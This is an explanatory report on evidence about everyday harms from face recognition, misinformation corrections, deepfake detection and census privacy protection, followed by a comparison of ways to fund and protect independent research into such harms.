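The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition programs that companies submit. For its 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. It found that false matches, in which a program mistakes one person for another, varied much more between groups than missed matches did. In a search of a police database, a false match can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

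Face recognition programs have become much more accurate. From 2020 to 2025, the best program's rate of missed matches fell by two-thirds in one standard test, with false matches held at about one in 33,000. But gaps between groups remain, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Across ten of the best programs, false matches were on average 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. The top program's false match rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35–50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

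These figures come from a hard test which, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are easier to confuse. The most extreme ratios are also unreliable, because narrow groups have fewer photographs and a mislabelled photograph can count as a false match. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. The company has an interest in a low figure, but it may know more about how customers use the programs.

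The federation followed companies that had submitted several versions over the years. Some had substantially reduced the gaps within two or three years of their first test, but others had not, and in some cases the relative gap grew even as total errors fell. The same chief scientist said that NIST's results had helped his company find and correct differences between racial groups. Public testing is therefore useful to companies that want to improve, and it puts some pressure on the rest.

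None of this shows that fewer people are being wrongly arrested. By March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests after a false match had been documented in the United States, mostly of Black people. Police forces generally don't have to publish how many searches they run or how many go wrong, so there is no error rate to track. False matches could even increase as accuracy improves. If a new program makes half as many mistakes per search but police use it three times as often, the number of mistakes rises by half.

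### A fairer program that nobody has to use

A police force could have found a fairer facial recognition program in 2019. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* notes that NIST had identified six suppliers whose search programs had "undetectable" differences in false matches between groups. The association represents the industry, but the finding is NIST's. It shows that large gaps were avoidable, at least with good photographs.

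Suppliers choose whether to submit their programs to NIST, and police forces and shops do not have to buy the ones that test better. Customers can also keep using an old version for years after the supplier has improved the program. Slides by NIST's Patrick Grother list the use of a "legacy algorithm" as a risk.

Settings also matter. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning group, tested Amazon's program at its default threshold, accepting any match that scored above 80%. The program wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that its instructions recommended a threshold of 99% for police work. Users had to know about the higher threshold and choose it themselves.

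Even a facial recognition program that was equally accurate across demographic groups would not have helped Christopher Gatlin. Police searched for a match to a grainy photograph of a hooded man whose face was partly hidden, then steered the victim towards identifying Gatlin. He spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Having a person check the match is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people also struggle with such photographs and tend to trust the computer.

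Laws and regulators have had a more direct effect. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for shoplifters, mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods. It used poor photographs and barely trained its staff, who followed, confronted and searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, found that false alarms were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. The ban ended the harm from one system, which an audit alone could not have done. The evidence came from the FTC's own investigation, so academic research deserves at most some of the credit, for prompting regulators to look for such differences in error rates.

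Several states and cities have also restricted police use of facial recognition. Montana and Utah require a warrant, and Detroit requires other evidence before officers put a matched suspect in a line-up. San Francisco and Boston have banned police use, which also prevents arrests of guilty people that the technology would have led to. Internal police rules are less dependable. New York's police department tells officers to treat a match only as a lead, but they still arrested Trevis Williams after the victim picked him from a photo line-up. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.

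### Notes under misleading posts

Community Notes, a scheme on X (formerly Twitter), lets volunteers write corrections to misleading posts. X displays a correction once enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since introduced similar schemes. Community Notes owes something to publicly funded research, although it is hard to say how much. Its website quotes several misinformation scholars who have held NSF grants, according to Indicator, and at least one of them lost a grant in the cancellations of April 2025.

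Estimates of how much Community Notes reduce the spread of posts on X differ widely. An experiment on X found that showing a note cut reposts by up to 34%, according to *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025). *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimated that a note cut further growth in reposts by 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. But *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that expanding the scheme had no statistically significant effect on reposts or likes. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one research team found a 61% reduction in spread in one paper and no effect on engagement in another.

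The studies may conflict mostly because they measure different things. Suppose a false post would normally get 10,000 reposts, and a note correcting it halves later reposts. A note that appears after 2,000 reposts prevents 4,000, and one that appears after 8,000 prevents only 1,000. If only one false post in ten ever gets a note, the total spread of false posts falls by 4% in the first case and 1% in the second. A researcher who studies only posts with notes will find a large effect, while one who studies the whole site may find none.

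Timing seems to be the main weakness of community fact-checking notes. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) found that notes worked better the earlier they appeared, and the 2023 study suggested delay as a reason for its null result. Very late notes may draw attention to a post that people had stopped sharing.

Reposts also measure only exposure. There is some evidence about belief. In an experiment, people who saw notes were better at identifying misleading posts, and they trusted the notes more than plain warning labels, whatever their politics. But notes attract angrier replies, and the accounts they target seem to keep their followers. To show that notes reduced harm, researchers would have to find out whether fewer readers acted on the false claim, for example by refusing a vaccine or sending money to a scammer.

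Advance warnings, sometimes called prebunking, teach people to recognise a manipulative technique before they meet it. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek of Cambridge University and colleagues, some of them at Google, showed short videos about such techniques as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, viewers were about 5% better than other users at recognising the technique in a one-question test. The videos therefore had an effect outside the laboratory, and they would be cheap to show on a large scale. But the test provides little evidence about whether the same viewers would resist a false story a month later.

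### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

Researchers usually score a deepfake detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Many detectors score close to 1 on academic test sets.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on fakes that people had encountered. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, gathered in 2024 from social media and from users of a detection service, and covers 88 websites and 52 languages. Compared with earlier tests, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so a 50% drop would leave a detector with a near-perfect score close to that level.

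Commercial detectors did better, as did open-source ones after further training on the new material, but none matched human forensic analysts. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. The paper also lists later tests with similar results, including one in which degrading a file's quality was enough to defeat most open-source detectors. It presents a new detector, which is a reason to stress the failings of others, but the tests it cites come from several separate groups.

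Even 90% accuracy would be too low for many uses. Suppose a website checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake and the rest genuine, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of each. It catches 90 fakes and wrongly flags 990 genuine videos, so 11 out of 12 flagged videos are genuine. The site could have people check all 1,080 flagged videos, but it couldn't safely delete them automatically.

Detection research has produced tools that fall behind each new generation of fakes, and the people who most need them often can't use them. A mother who hears what sounds like her son crying on the phone is unlikely to run the call through a detector. The NSF's cancellations also ended some American work on detection and on proving where an image came from. Proving an image's origin may stay useful longer than detection because it doesn't depend on spotting a fake's flaws.

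By contrast, Google said that user reports of ads with deepfake impersonations fell by 90% in 2024, after it changed its policy and permanently suspended more than 700,000 advertisers' accounts. This is the company's own figure, and some of the scammers may have moved to other sites, but user reports measure harm more directly than an AUC does.

### Noise in the 2020 census

Differential privacy is the most ambitious product of privacy research. AI developers can train models with it, but its largest public test was outside AI, when the US Census Bureau used it to protect people's answers to the 2020 census.

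The US Census Bureau publishes totals for areas as small as a city block, without names. But it published about 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, and someone with enough computing power can treat them as equations and solve for the individual answers. In *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, Abowd and Hawes (2022) describe how the bureau, where both worked, tried this on its own tables. The reconstructed records matched the confidential ones on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity 91.8% of the time. By linking the reconstructed records to commercial databases, the bureau could correctly identify 24.8% of the people it tried to identify. When it used its own confidential file to simulate a perfect database, it could identify 75.5%. The old protection, which swapped some households between nearby areas, had largely failed.

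Differential privacy adds random noise to each published figure, so an outsider can't separate one person's effect on the figure from the noise. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the amount of noise. In a simple version, which *DeSIA* (2025) uses in its tests, the noise for each count has an average size of 1/ε.

Suppose seven Korean Americans live on a block and ε is 0.5. The average error is then two people, so the published count might be 5 or 10. If one of the seven had not answered, the true count would have been six. Any published figure is at most about 1.65 times (e to the power of 0.5) as likely in one case as in the other, so it reveals little about whether that person is in the data. The same noise would change a county's count of 7,000 by only about 0.03%.

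Each additional statistic about the same people uses up more of the privacy budget, because the ε values add up. The bureau's test data from April 2021 had a total ε of 12.2, and it later raised the budget to improve accuracy. At 12.2, the limit is a factor of almost 200,000, which guarantees very little. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) criticizes the system for this, quoting a warning about "privacy in name only" from a 2019 paper by Cynthia Dwork, one of the method's inventors, and colleagues. It also calls the census results inaccurate. The bureau's researchers argue in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) that the 2020 system defeats the attack in practice, and that no available alternative does so while staying accurate enough for drawing voting districts.

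The main public objection was about accuracy. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found that the April 2021 version changed the population of an average precinct by 18 people, or about 1%. They argued that this made it impossible to draw districts of equal population, as the courts require. They also found that the system tended to hide racial and political variety because of the later step that removes absurd results such as negative counts.

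Cianfarani and Cohen (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, repeated the test on 93 sets of state legislative districts. They confirmed that maps drawn to a 5% limit on population differences often exceeded it when checked against data without the new noise. Aiming for 4% instead eliminated the problem in 90% of the sets. They concluded that Alabama, which had sued to stop the new method, had no support for its claim that the noise prevented fair state districts. The lower target does not cover congressional districts, which many states balance to within one person. It also leaves the number of majority-Black districts uncertain. When they drew Georgia state house maps to have as many such districts as possible, 66% of the maps had a different number on the other data.

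In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned added noise from all new Census Bureau statistics. The bureau must publish less detailed figures or, as a last resort, withhold them. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the aim is accuracy, and that the ban also covers household swapping. The bureau added no noise to the state totals that decide seats in Congress, although some supporters of the ban blame noise for shifting political power to Democratic states, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the bureau's adoption of added noise, expects most map-drawers to find the 2030 data unusable if the ban stays.

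The 2020 system certainly reduced a risk that the bureau had measured. Nobody knows how much harm it prevented, because the attack was a simulation and an outsider who identified somebody would have no reason to announce it. The harm from abandoning it is easier to see. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports that the first results of the bureau's main annual survey came out six weeks late in 2026, and that by November the next set had no release date. Experts expect to lose detailed figures on rural areas and on racial and ethnic minorities. Researchers who study discrimination need such figures. The Dutch student-grant audit, for example, relied on official totals by migration background.

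## Who could pay, and who would choose the questions?

Companies hold most of the evidence on everyday AI harms, and the NSF showed in 2025 how quickly a government can withdraw public money. The table compares six funding models on who chooses the projects, how steady the money is, who can cancel it, and whose interests could distort the results. A levy that pays for research council grants probably does best overall, but the closest working example is a levy on gambling.

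| Model | Who chooses the projects | How steady the money is | Who can cancel it | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research council grants | Outside reviewers, within the council's priorities | A few years per grant | The council, sometimes under political pressure | The council may avoid work that annoys ministers |
| Joint funding with a company | The council's reviewers | Lasts while both partners want it | Either partner | The company helps define the subject |
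| Institute funded equally by government and industry | A committee that the sponsors do not appoint | Plans run for five years | Either side can withdraw its share | Both sponsors have a stake in the findings |
| Compulsory levy | Whichever body the law names | Follows the industry's revenue | Ministers or legislators | The research budget grows with the industry |
| Legal settlements | Lawyers, with a judge's approval | One payment | A judge | Lawyers and defendants may favour friends |
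| Grants from a regulator | The regulator's office | Yearly budget | The regulator or whoever funds it | The regulator may avoid paying its critics |

### Research councils and university institutes

A government can fund this research through a research council right away, because the reviewers and payment systems already exist. Legislators can reserve part of the budget for a subject to protect it from changing priorities. Matias and Epps (2025) recall in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* that in 1990 the leaders of the Human Genome Project set aside 3–5% of their annual research budget for ethical, legal and social questions. The same share of the NSF's AI spending in the early 2020s would have been $24 million to $40 million a year, compared with about $20 million for its programmes devoted to trustworthy AI.

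The Federation of American Scientists suggested a cheaper option, in which the NSF could ask every applicant for an AI grant to explain how the project would make AI more trustworthy, and tell reviewers to favour good answers. This might improve some technical projects, but applicants could also learn to write good answers without changing their projects. It would not help researchers who aren't building AI, such as a sociologist who wants to audit a hiring filter.

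University institutes can keep a team together for longer than a single project could. But an institute such as TRAILS, which has a five-year NSF award, has to find a new sponsor when the award ends. A government could instead give the university an endowment to invest, and the university would spend only part of the return. If the institute spent 4% of the endowment each year, it would need $100 million to match TRAILS's $4 million a year.

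A later minister could not cancel money that the university had already invested, though the government could still threaten the university's other grants. But outsiders could not easily redirect an endowed institute whose questions had become outdated, which is a serious risk in a field where products change within months.

### Sharing the cost with a company

The NSF and Amazon planned to put about $10 million each into a three-year programme on fairness in AI, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). They announced a group of projects each year from 2020 to 2022. The last group was due to receive up to $9.5 million.

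The NSF kept Amazon out of the selection. Amazon's employees and consultants could join a proposal only if their main post was at another organisation, such as a university, and they took part in that role. These rules stopped the company from picking researchers it liked.

Amazon could still influence the subject of the research. The last round offered $600,000 to $1 million per project (NSF, 2021). Each project needed a leader with computer science expertise and had to show "computational innovation". The stated goal was trustworthy AI that people would readily accept and deploy. An audit of employers' call-back rates would therefore have needed a new algorithm and a computing expert in charge. A study likely to conclude that employers should abandon a hiring filter would have fitted the goal badly. The emphasis on computing may have come from the NSF's computer science directorate, which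 would probably have wanted it even without Amazon's involvement.

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard legal scholar, made the best-known criticism in 2019. He argued that the NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its review process for a tiny fraction of what the company spent on research, and was weakening public science as a counterweight to industry. Amazon had an obvious interest in the subject because it had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs. Its role was also easy to miss in the public record. The NSF warns in its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* that the budgets in its list of awards leave out Amazon's share.

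A company can bias research in a field without asking any scientist to cheat. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest researchers whose methods or opinions already suit it. Those researchers then publish more, win promotion and train the next generation. A company can also fund sound research on other causes of a problem its product contributes to, as Coca-Cola did with studies of inactivity and obesity. An AI company could do the same by funding research on how gullible users are but none on how its chatbot flatters them.

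Control over study design matters too. In one collaboration between Meta and outside academics, leaving Facebook before the 2020 US election was associated with 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for the study's many outcomes, so the team did not count the result as significant. The correction was defensible, but Meta's own research on its benefits to well-being had used a looser cutoff of 0.1, which even the corrected p-value would have passed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to this double standard.

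Companies that fund research alone keep even more control. Matias and Epps criticize a scheme in which OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. By comparison, the median project grant from the main US funder of mental health research was $642,918 in 2024. They argue that such small studies inevitably end inconclusively, and that the company was withholding the records researchers needed most, which show how people use the product. They also found in their own work that grieving families refuse to talk to scientists who take money from companies the families blame.

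A small study can be enough to test a questionnaire or document a new kind of harm. Public funders also make small grants, including the £18,000 awards from Responsible AI UK. The missing records and the families' distrust are harder to fix with more money. Matias and Epps want AI companies to commit 3–5% of their research budgets to independent safety science. A company that spends $10 billion a year on research would contribute $300 million to $500 million a year. That money would be independent only if somebody other than the company controlled it.

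### An institute that neither side controls

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has done this for air pollution since 1980, with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry. Its then president, Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, traces it to a 1977 law that made vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. The agency and the companies distrusted each other and produced rival studies. The agency's head and the companies' chief executives eventually agreed to pay for research that both could trust. It works like this:

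1. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on who sits on the board.
2. The board appoints a research committee and a separate review committee, and the sponsors have no veto over the members.
3. HEI consults its sponsors and others on which questions matter, and writes a five-year plan.
4. The research committee chooses studies by open competition.
5. The review committee checks each finished study, with access to all the underlying data, and writes a commentary.
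6. HEI publishes every result with its commentary, whether or not the study found harm.

The sponsors can influence the questions but not the choice of scientists or the answers. The scientists may publish in journals, but they must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran, so they can't leave out the inconvenient ones. HEI takes no position on policy. Its board worried that if HEI backed a rule, readers would suspect that its later findings were meant to justify that position.

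HEI's hardest test concerned two studies, by researchers at Harvard and the American Cancer Society, that linked fine particles in the air to earlier death. The EPA relied on them for its 1997 air standards. Manufacturing, power, steel, car and other industries then spent "untold millions" trying to disprove the science and defeat the rules, according to *Prevailing winds*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. HEI obtained the confidential data and commissioned an independent reanalysis. A check of a sample of about 250 Harvard records found two discrepancies in the date of death and two in the cause. The reanalysis, published in 2000, confirmed the original findings. HEI upheld these findings even though they went against the interests of the car companies that helped to fund it, which is strong evidence that its safeguards work.

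HEI's report did not end the argument. A Fox News commentary complained that it came three years after the EPA finalised its rules, and that the results were weaker than campaigners claimed. The complaint about the delay is fair, and a similar delay would be worse for AI, since an employer might replace its hiring software several times in three years.

The safeguards also cost money. In the year to June 2025, HEI's main programme spent $4.8 million on studies and $3.7 million on planning, selection, management, review and publication, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The second sum is about 77 cents for every dollar spent on studies.

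An AI version would need companies to have the same motives as the car makers, as well as the same rules. Car makers joined partly because the law already required them to test their emissions, and a shared institute offered a cheaper and more credible way to comply. AI companies have no comparable general duty to study discrimination or dependence among their users. Without one, a company could refuse to join, or leave after the first bad result. A legislature that wanted an AI institute on this model would do better to impose the testing duty first.

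### A levy on AI companies

Under a levy, companies can't choose how much to give or who receives the money. The Gambling Act 2005 gave British ministers the power to charge gambling companies for work on gambling harm, but for almost two decades ministers relied on voluntary donations and left both choices to the companies. In April 2025 the government replaced the donations with a levy. Online operators pay 1.1% of what they keep after paying winnings, casinos and betting shops generally pay 0.5%, and some smaller sectors pay 0.1% or 0.2%.

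The government expected the gambling levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year. Half is for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research. The research share comes to nearly £20 million a year, about twice the yearly budget of Responsible AI UK. UKRI runs the research programme, so gambling companies have no say over individual grants.

How much would the same rates raise from AI? The answer depends on how much AI companies earn from British customers, so the table uses three invented totals:

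| Yearly AI revenue in Britain | Levy of 0.1% | Levy of 0.5% | Levy of 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 billion | £5 million | £25 million | £55 million |
| £10 billion | £10 million | £50 million | £110 million |
| £20 billion | £20 million | £100 million | £220 million |

A 0.5% charge on £10 billion of company revenue would raise £50 million a year, and a fifth of that would give researchers £10 million. But people harmed by AI mostly need refunds, corrections or legal help, and less often need a clinic, so a larger share could go to research. If companies passed the whole charge on to customers, a £20 monthly subscription would rise by 10p.

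Officials would have to decide what counts as AI revenue, which is harder than counting bets. Suppose a recruitment firm earns £100 from a hiring filter and pays £60 of that to the company whose language model it uses. If both firms owe a levy on their full revenue, the levy applies to £160 of revenue for a product that sold for £100. The government could let firms deduct payments to other levy payers, but this would add paperwork. Without a clear definition, a software company could also avoid the levy by claiming AI is a free feature of its ordinary product.

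A levy would also charge the wrong people for some harms. The Dutch tax authorities built their childcare score themselves and sold nothing, so they would have owed nothing. Somebody who gives away the open-weight model behind a fake-image app would owe nothing either. Frontier companies would object that they were paying for research on harms from other people's simpler systems. That objection is reasonable, but gambling companies also pay for research on gambling in general, whichever company a particular gambler used.

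If a levy on AI revenue funded the research, the budget would halve if that revenue halved after a boom, unless the research council had built up a reserve in the good years. Ministers can also take money from a fund or change its purpose, but levy payers are unlikely to support this, because they will ask why they are still paying.

### Money from settlements

When a company settles a lawsuit covering millions of people, sending each person their share may cost more than the share is worth. American judges can then approve payments to organisations whose work should benefit the same people. Lawyers call this *cy pres*, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible".

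Google once agreed to pay $8.5 million over claims that it had passed users' search terms to other websites. After legal fees and costs, about $5.3 million remained for the roughly 129 million people covered, or 4 cents each, so the lawyers proposed giving it to six organisations for work on internet privacy, including centres at Harvard and Stanford. Objectors complained that Google had already supported some recipients and that lawyers in the case had studied at others. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the users had suffered the kind of harm that lets people sue. The two sides later agreed on a $23 million settlement that paid users directly.

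Facebook was accused of violating privacy with Beacon, a feature that told people's friends what they had bought on other websites. About $6.5 million from the settlement went to a new foundation that gave grants for work on online privacy. Facebook's director of public policy sat on the foundation's board, so the company helped choose who would study privacy.

Settlements can fund research that ministers dislike, because the money is private and a judge oversees it. However, they cannot support a steady programme, because the sum depends on who gets caught and can afford to pay, and it arrives years after the harm. Clearview AI, which built a face recognition database from online photographs, had so little cash that its 2025 settlement instead gave the people in the case a claim on 23% of the company's value, which a research centre could hardly rely on to pay staff.

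### Grants from a regulator

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has run a contributions programme since 2004. It gives roughly C$500,000 a year to universities and non-profit groups for research and public education on privacy, mainly in relation to businesses. The office chooses the projects and can use the results in its guidance and investigations. The researchers it funds therefore have a reader who can act on their findings, which research council grants do not guarantee.

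The programme's yearly budget is less than half of what CIFAR awarded in a single round for social research on AI safety. The programme would be a poor source of funding for a hiring audit with thousands of applications, but it could pay for a pilot to estimate how many applications the audit needs.

A regulator that awards grants also has a reputation to protect, so a researcher who wants to show that it ignored complaints about an AI company might reasonably apply elsewhere. The regulator could reduce this problem by letting outside reviewers rank the proposals and by publishing the results even when they make it look bad.

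### What foundations add

Foundations can support projects too informal for a research council or a company. The Mellon Foundation gave Emory University in Atlanta $1.3 million in 2023 and $1.8 million in 2026 for a network that studies AI through the humanities, according to Emory News' *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (2026). The network has passed on more than $150,000 to community projects. One examined gaps in retraining for Atlanta workers who lost jobs to automation. Another worked with a housing group to collect data on unlawful evictions, which led to a partnership with the mayor's office.

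Other donors have narrower aims. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 47 projects, mostly on frontier systems, and only two titles mention an everyday harm (misinformation and privacy). Schmidt Sciences argues that philanthropists should pay academics to do basic safety research because companies have weak incentives to do it. The same argument applies to research on discrimination, which companies have increasingly left to universities. But a donor can pick any subject and drop it without explaining, so foundations are better at starting a field than at sustaining one.

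### Making companies open their records

Funding alone would not give researchers access to a platform's or an employer's internal data. The European Union has gone furthest in forcing access, through Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and share counts. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed who funds them, can keep the data secure and are studying a serious risk to society. The regulator can then order the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

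The route to internal data opened only in October 2025, so most of researchers' early experience has been with public data, and that experience has been poor. That month the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The fine shows that the commission will enforce the rule, but it came more than two years after the obligations began to apply to X, which is longer than many research grants last.

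The article was written with social media in mind, and it leaves out most of the systems behind everyday AI harms, such as employers' hiring filters and tax authorities' fraud scores. Matias and Epps noted that regulators were still deciding at the end of 2025 whether the act would require OpenAI to give researchers access.

Strauss and colleagues propose a wider system for sharing AI companies' logs, modelled on the rules for reporting financial trades. For high-risk uses, a company would supply records of events with noise added to protect users, traces of what the system did at each step, and a description of the model's version, training and known limits. Approved academics would get samples up to a fixed size. Accredited auditors would see more, under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand anything. Many companies already record such traces in similar formats to monitor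 their own products, so the technical work would be modest.

The size of the academic samples would determine which harms anyone could study. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. A random sample of 10,000 weekly users would contain about 15 such people, far too few to compare teenagers with adults, while a sample of a million would contain about 1,500. The company could instead supply extra records of people its software had flagged, but those would leave out any cases the software had missed.

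Strauss and colleagues compare their scheme to the reports that banks must file on suspicious payments. The law protects banks that report in good faith and punishes misuse of the reports. The comparison suits regulators better than researchers because the reports are confidential. It also leaves open how to protect chatbot users, who have told these systems things they might not tell a doctor. Adding noise to the data works well for totals, as the census showed, but following one person's conversations over months requires detailed records. Researchers would probably have to study those records in a secure facility or ask users for permission.

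### Public computers and legal protection

Governments also lend researchers computing power. In 2024, the NSF started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to public computers and to services that companies donate. Britain has opened supercomputers for AI research in Bristol and Cambridge.

Most research on everyday harms needs less computing than research on frontier models. Suppose a sociologist wants a model to sort a million conversations by whether the user seems distressed. At 1,500 tokens (word fragments) each, the model has to process 1.5 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that costs $1,500, far less than a researcher's monthly salary. Public machines would still help her, because she could run an open-weight model on them without sending private conversations to another AI company, and no company could close her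 account over findings it disliked.

Researchers who test products from outside also need to know that nobody will punish them for it. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads from volunteers' browsers. Academics who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles had already gone to court to find out whether that would be a crime, and in 2020 a federal judge in Washington found that breaking a website's terms in this way did not violate the federal hacking law. The ruling helps the sociologist with her matched applications, but a website could still ban her or sue her for breach of contract.

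In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy protects people who look for software flaws more clearly than people who look for bias. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models responsibly. Such promises are easy to make, but a company can withdraw them. A law protecting auditors who follow set rules on privacy and disclosure would be more dependable, and would also cover smaller firms that never make such a promise.

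### Which models could have survived 2025?

Research council grants cancelled in the United States survived only with help from judges, and an institute with a five-year NSF award faced the same risk of cancellation. An endowed institute could have kept working, but a joint programme would have lost at least the government's half of its funding. The NSF–Amazon scheme had already made its last awards, but the new policy would have threatened any successor, because a call for research on "discrimination" uses one of the words the NSF searched for. Amazon could have paid for everything itself, but that would have made it a company programme.

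HEI is an imperfect test case. The EPA's grants for its core programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million the following year, while contributions from industry stayed near $5.3 million. HEI gives no reason for the fall, which may partly reflect the timing of payments. The EPA's separate contracts for energy research more than doubled, so its total support rose slightly. HEI kept publishing, but it spent $2.5 million more than it received. That left it with net assets of $5.9 million, enough for a little over two more years at that rate. The EPA has since confirmed that it will close its research office, one of HEI's listed sponsors, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump administration moves to shut down EPA science office*.

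The government supplied about 45% of the core funding from the two partners in the first of those years and 30% in the second. If it left altogether, HEI could keep the same committees and rules, but critics could call it an industry body. That would be a bigger problem than the lost money, so a government can damage this kind of institute by withdrawing even if the companies make up every dollar.

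The Trump administration would have had no control over money from private settlements, but in February 2025 the attorney general stopped the Justice Department from using federal settlements to fund outside groups. How independent a regulator's grants were from the government would have depended on the regulator. Canada's privacy commissioner answers to Parliament, whereas President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. Foundations offered emergency support to some researchers who had lost federal grants, but far too little to replace them.

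A levy would have survived only if its money had bypassed agencies the president controls. The NSF ended grants that Congress had already funded, so a levy paid into the NSF's budget would have been just as vulnerable. The United States already has a safer way to fund accounting standards. Since 2003, listed companies have paid a compulsory fee to support the private board that writes them. A federal regulator reviews the fee each year, but the board does not depend on annual spending laws. Congress could fund research on everyday AI harms in the same way, with a fee that goes straight to an institute whose committees work like HEI's. The president would still have some influence through the regulator, but could not cancel hundreds of projects at once.
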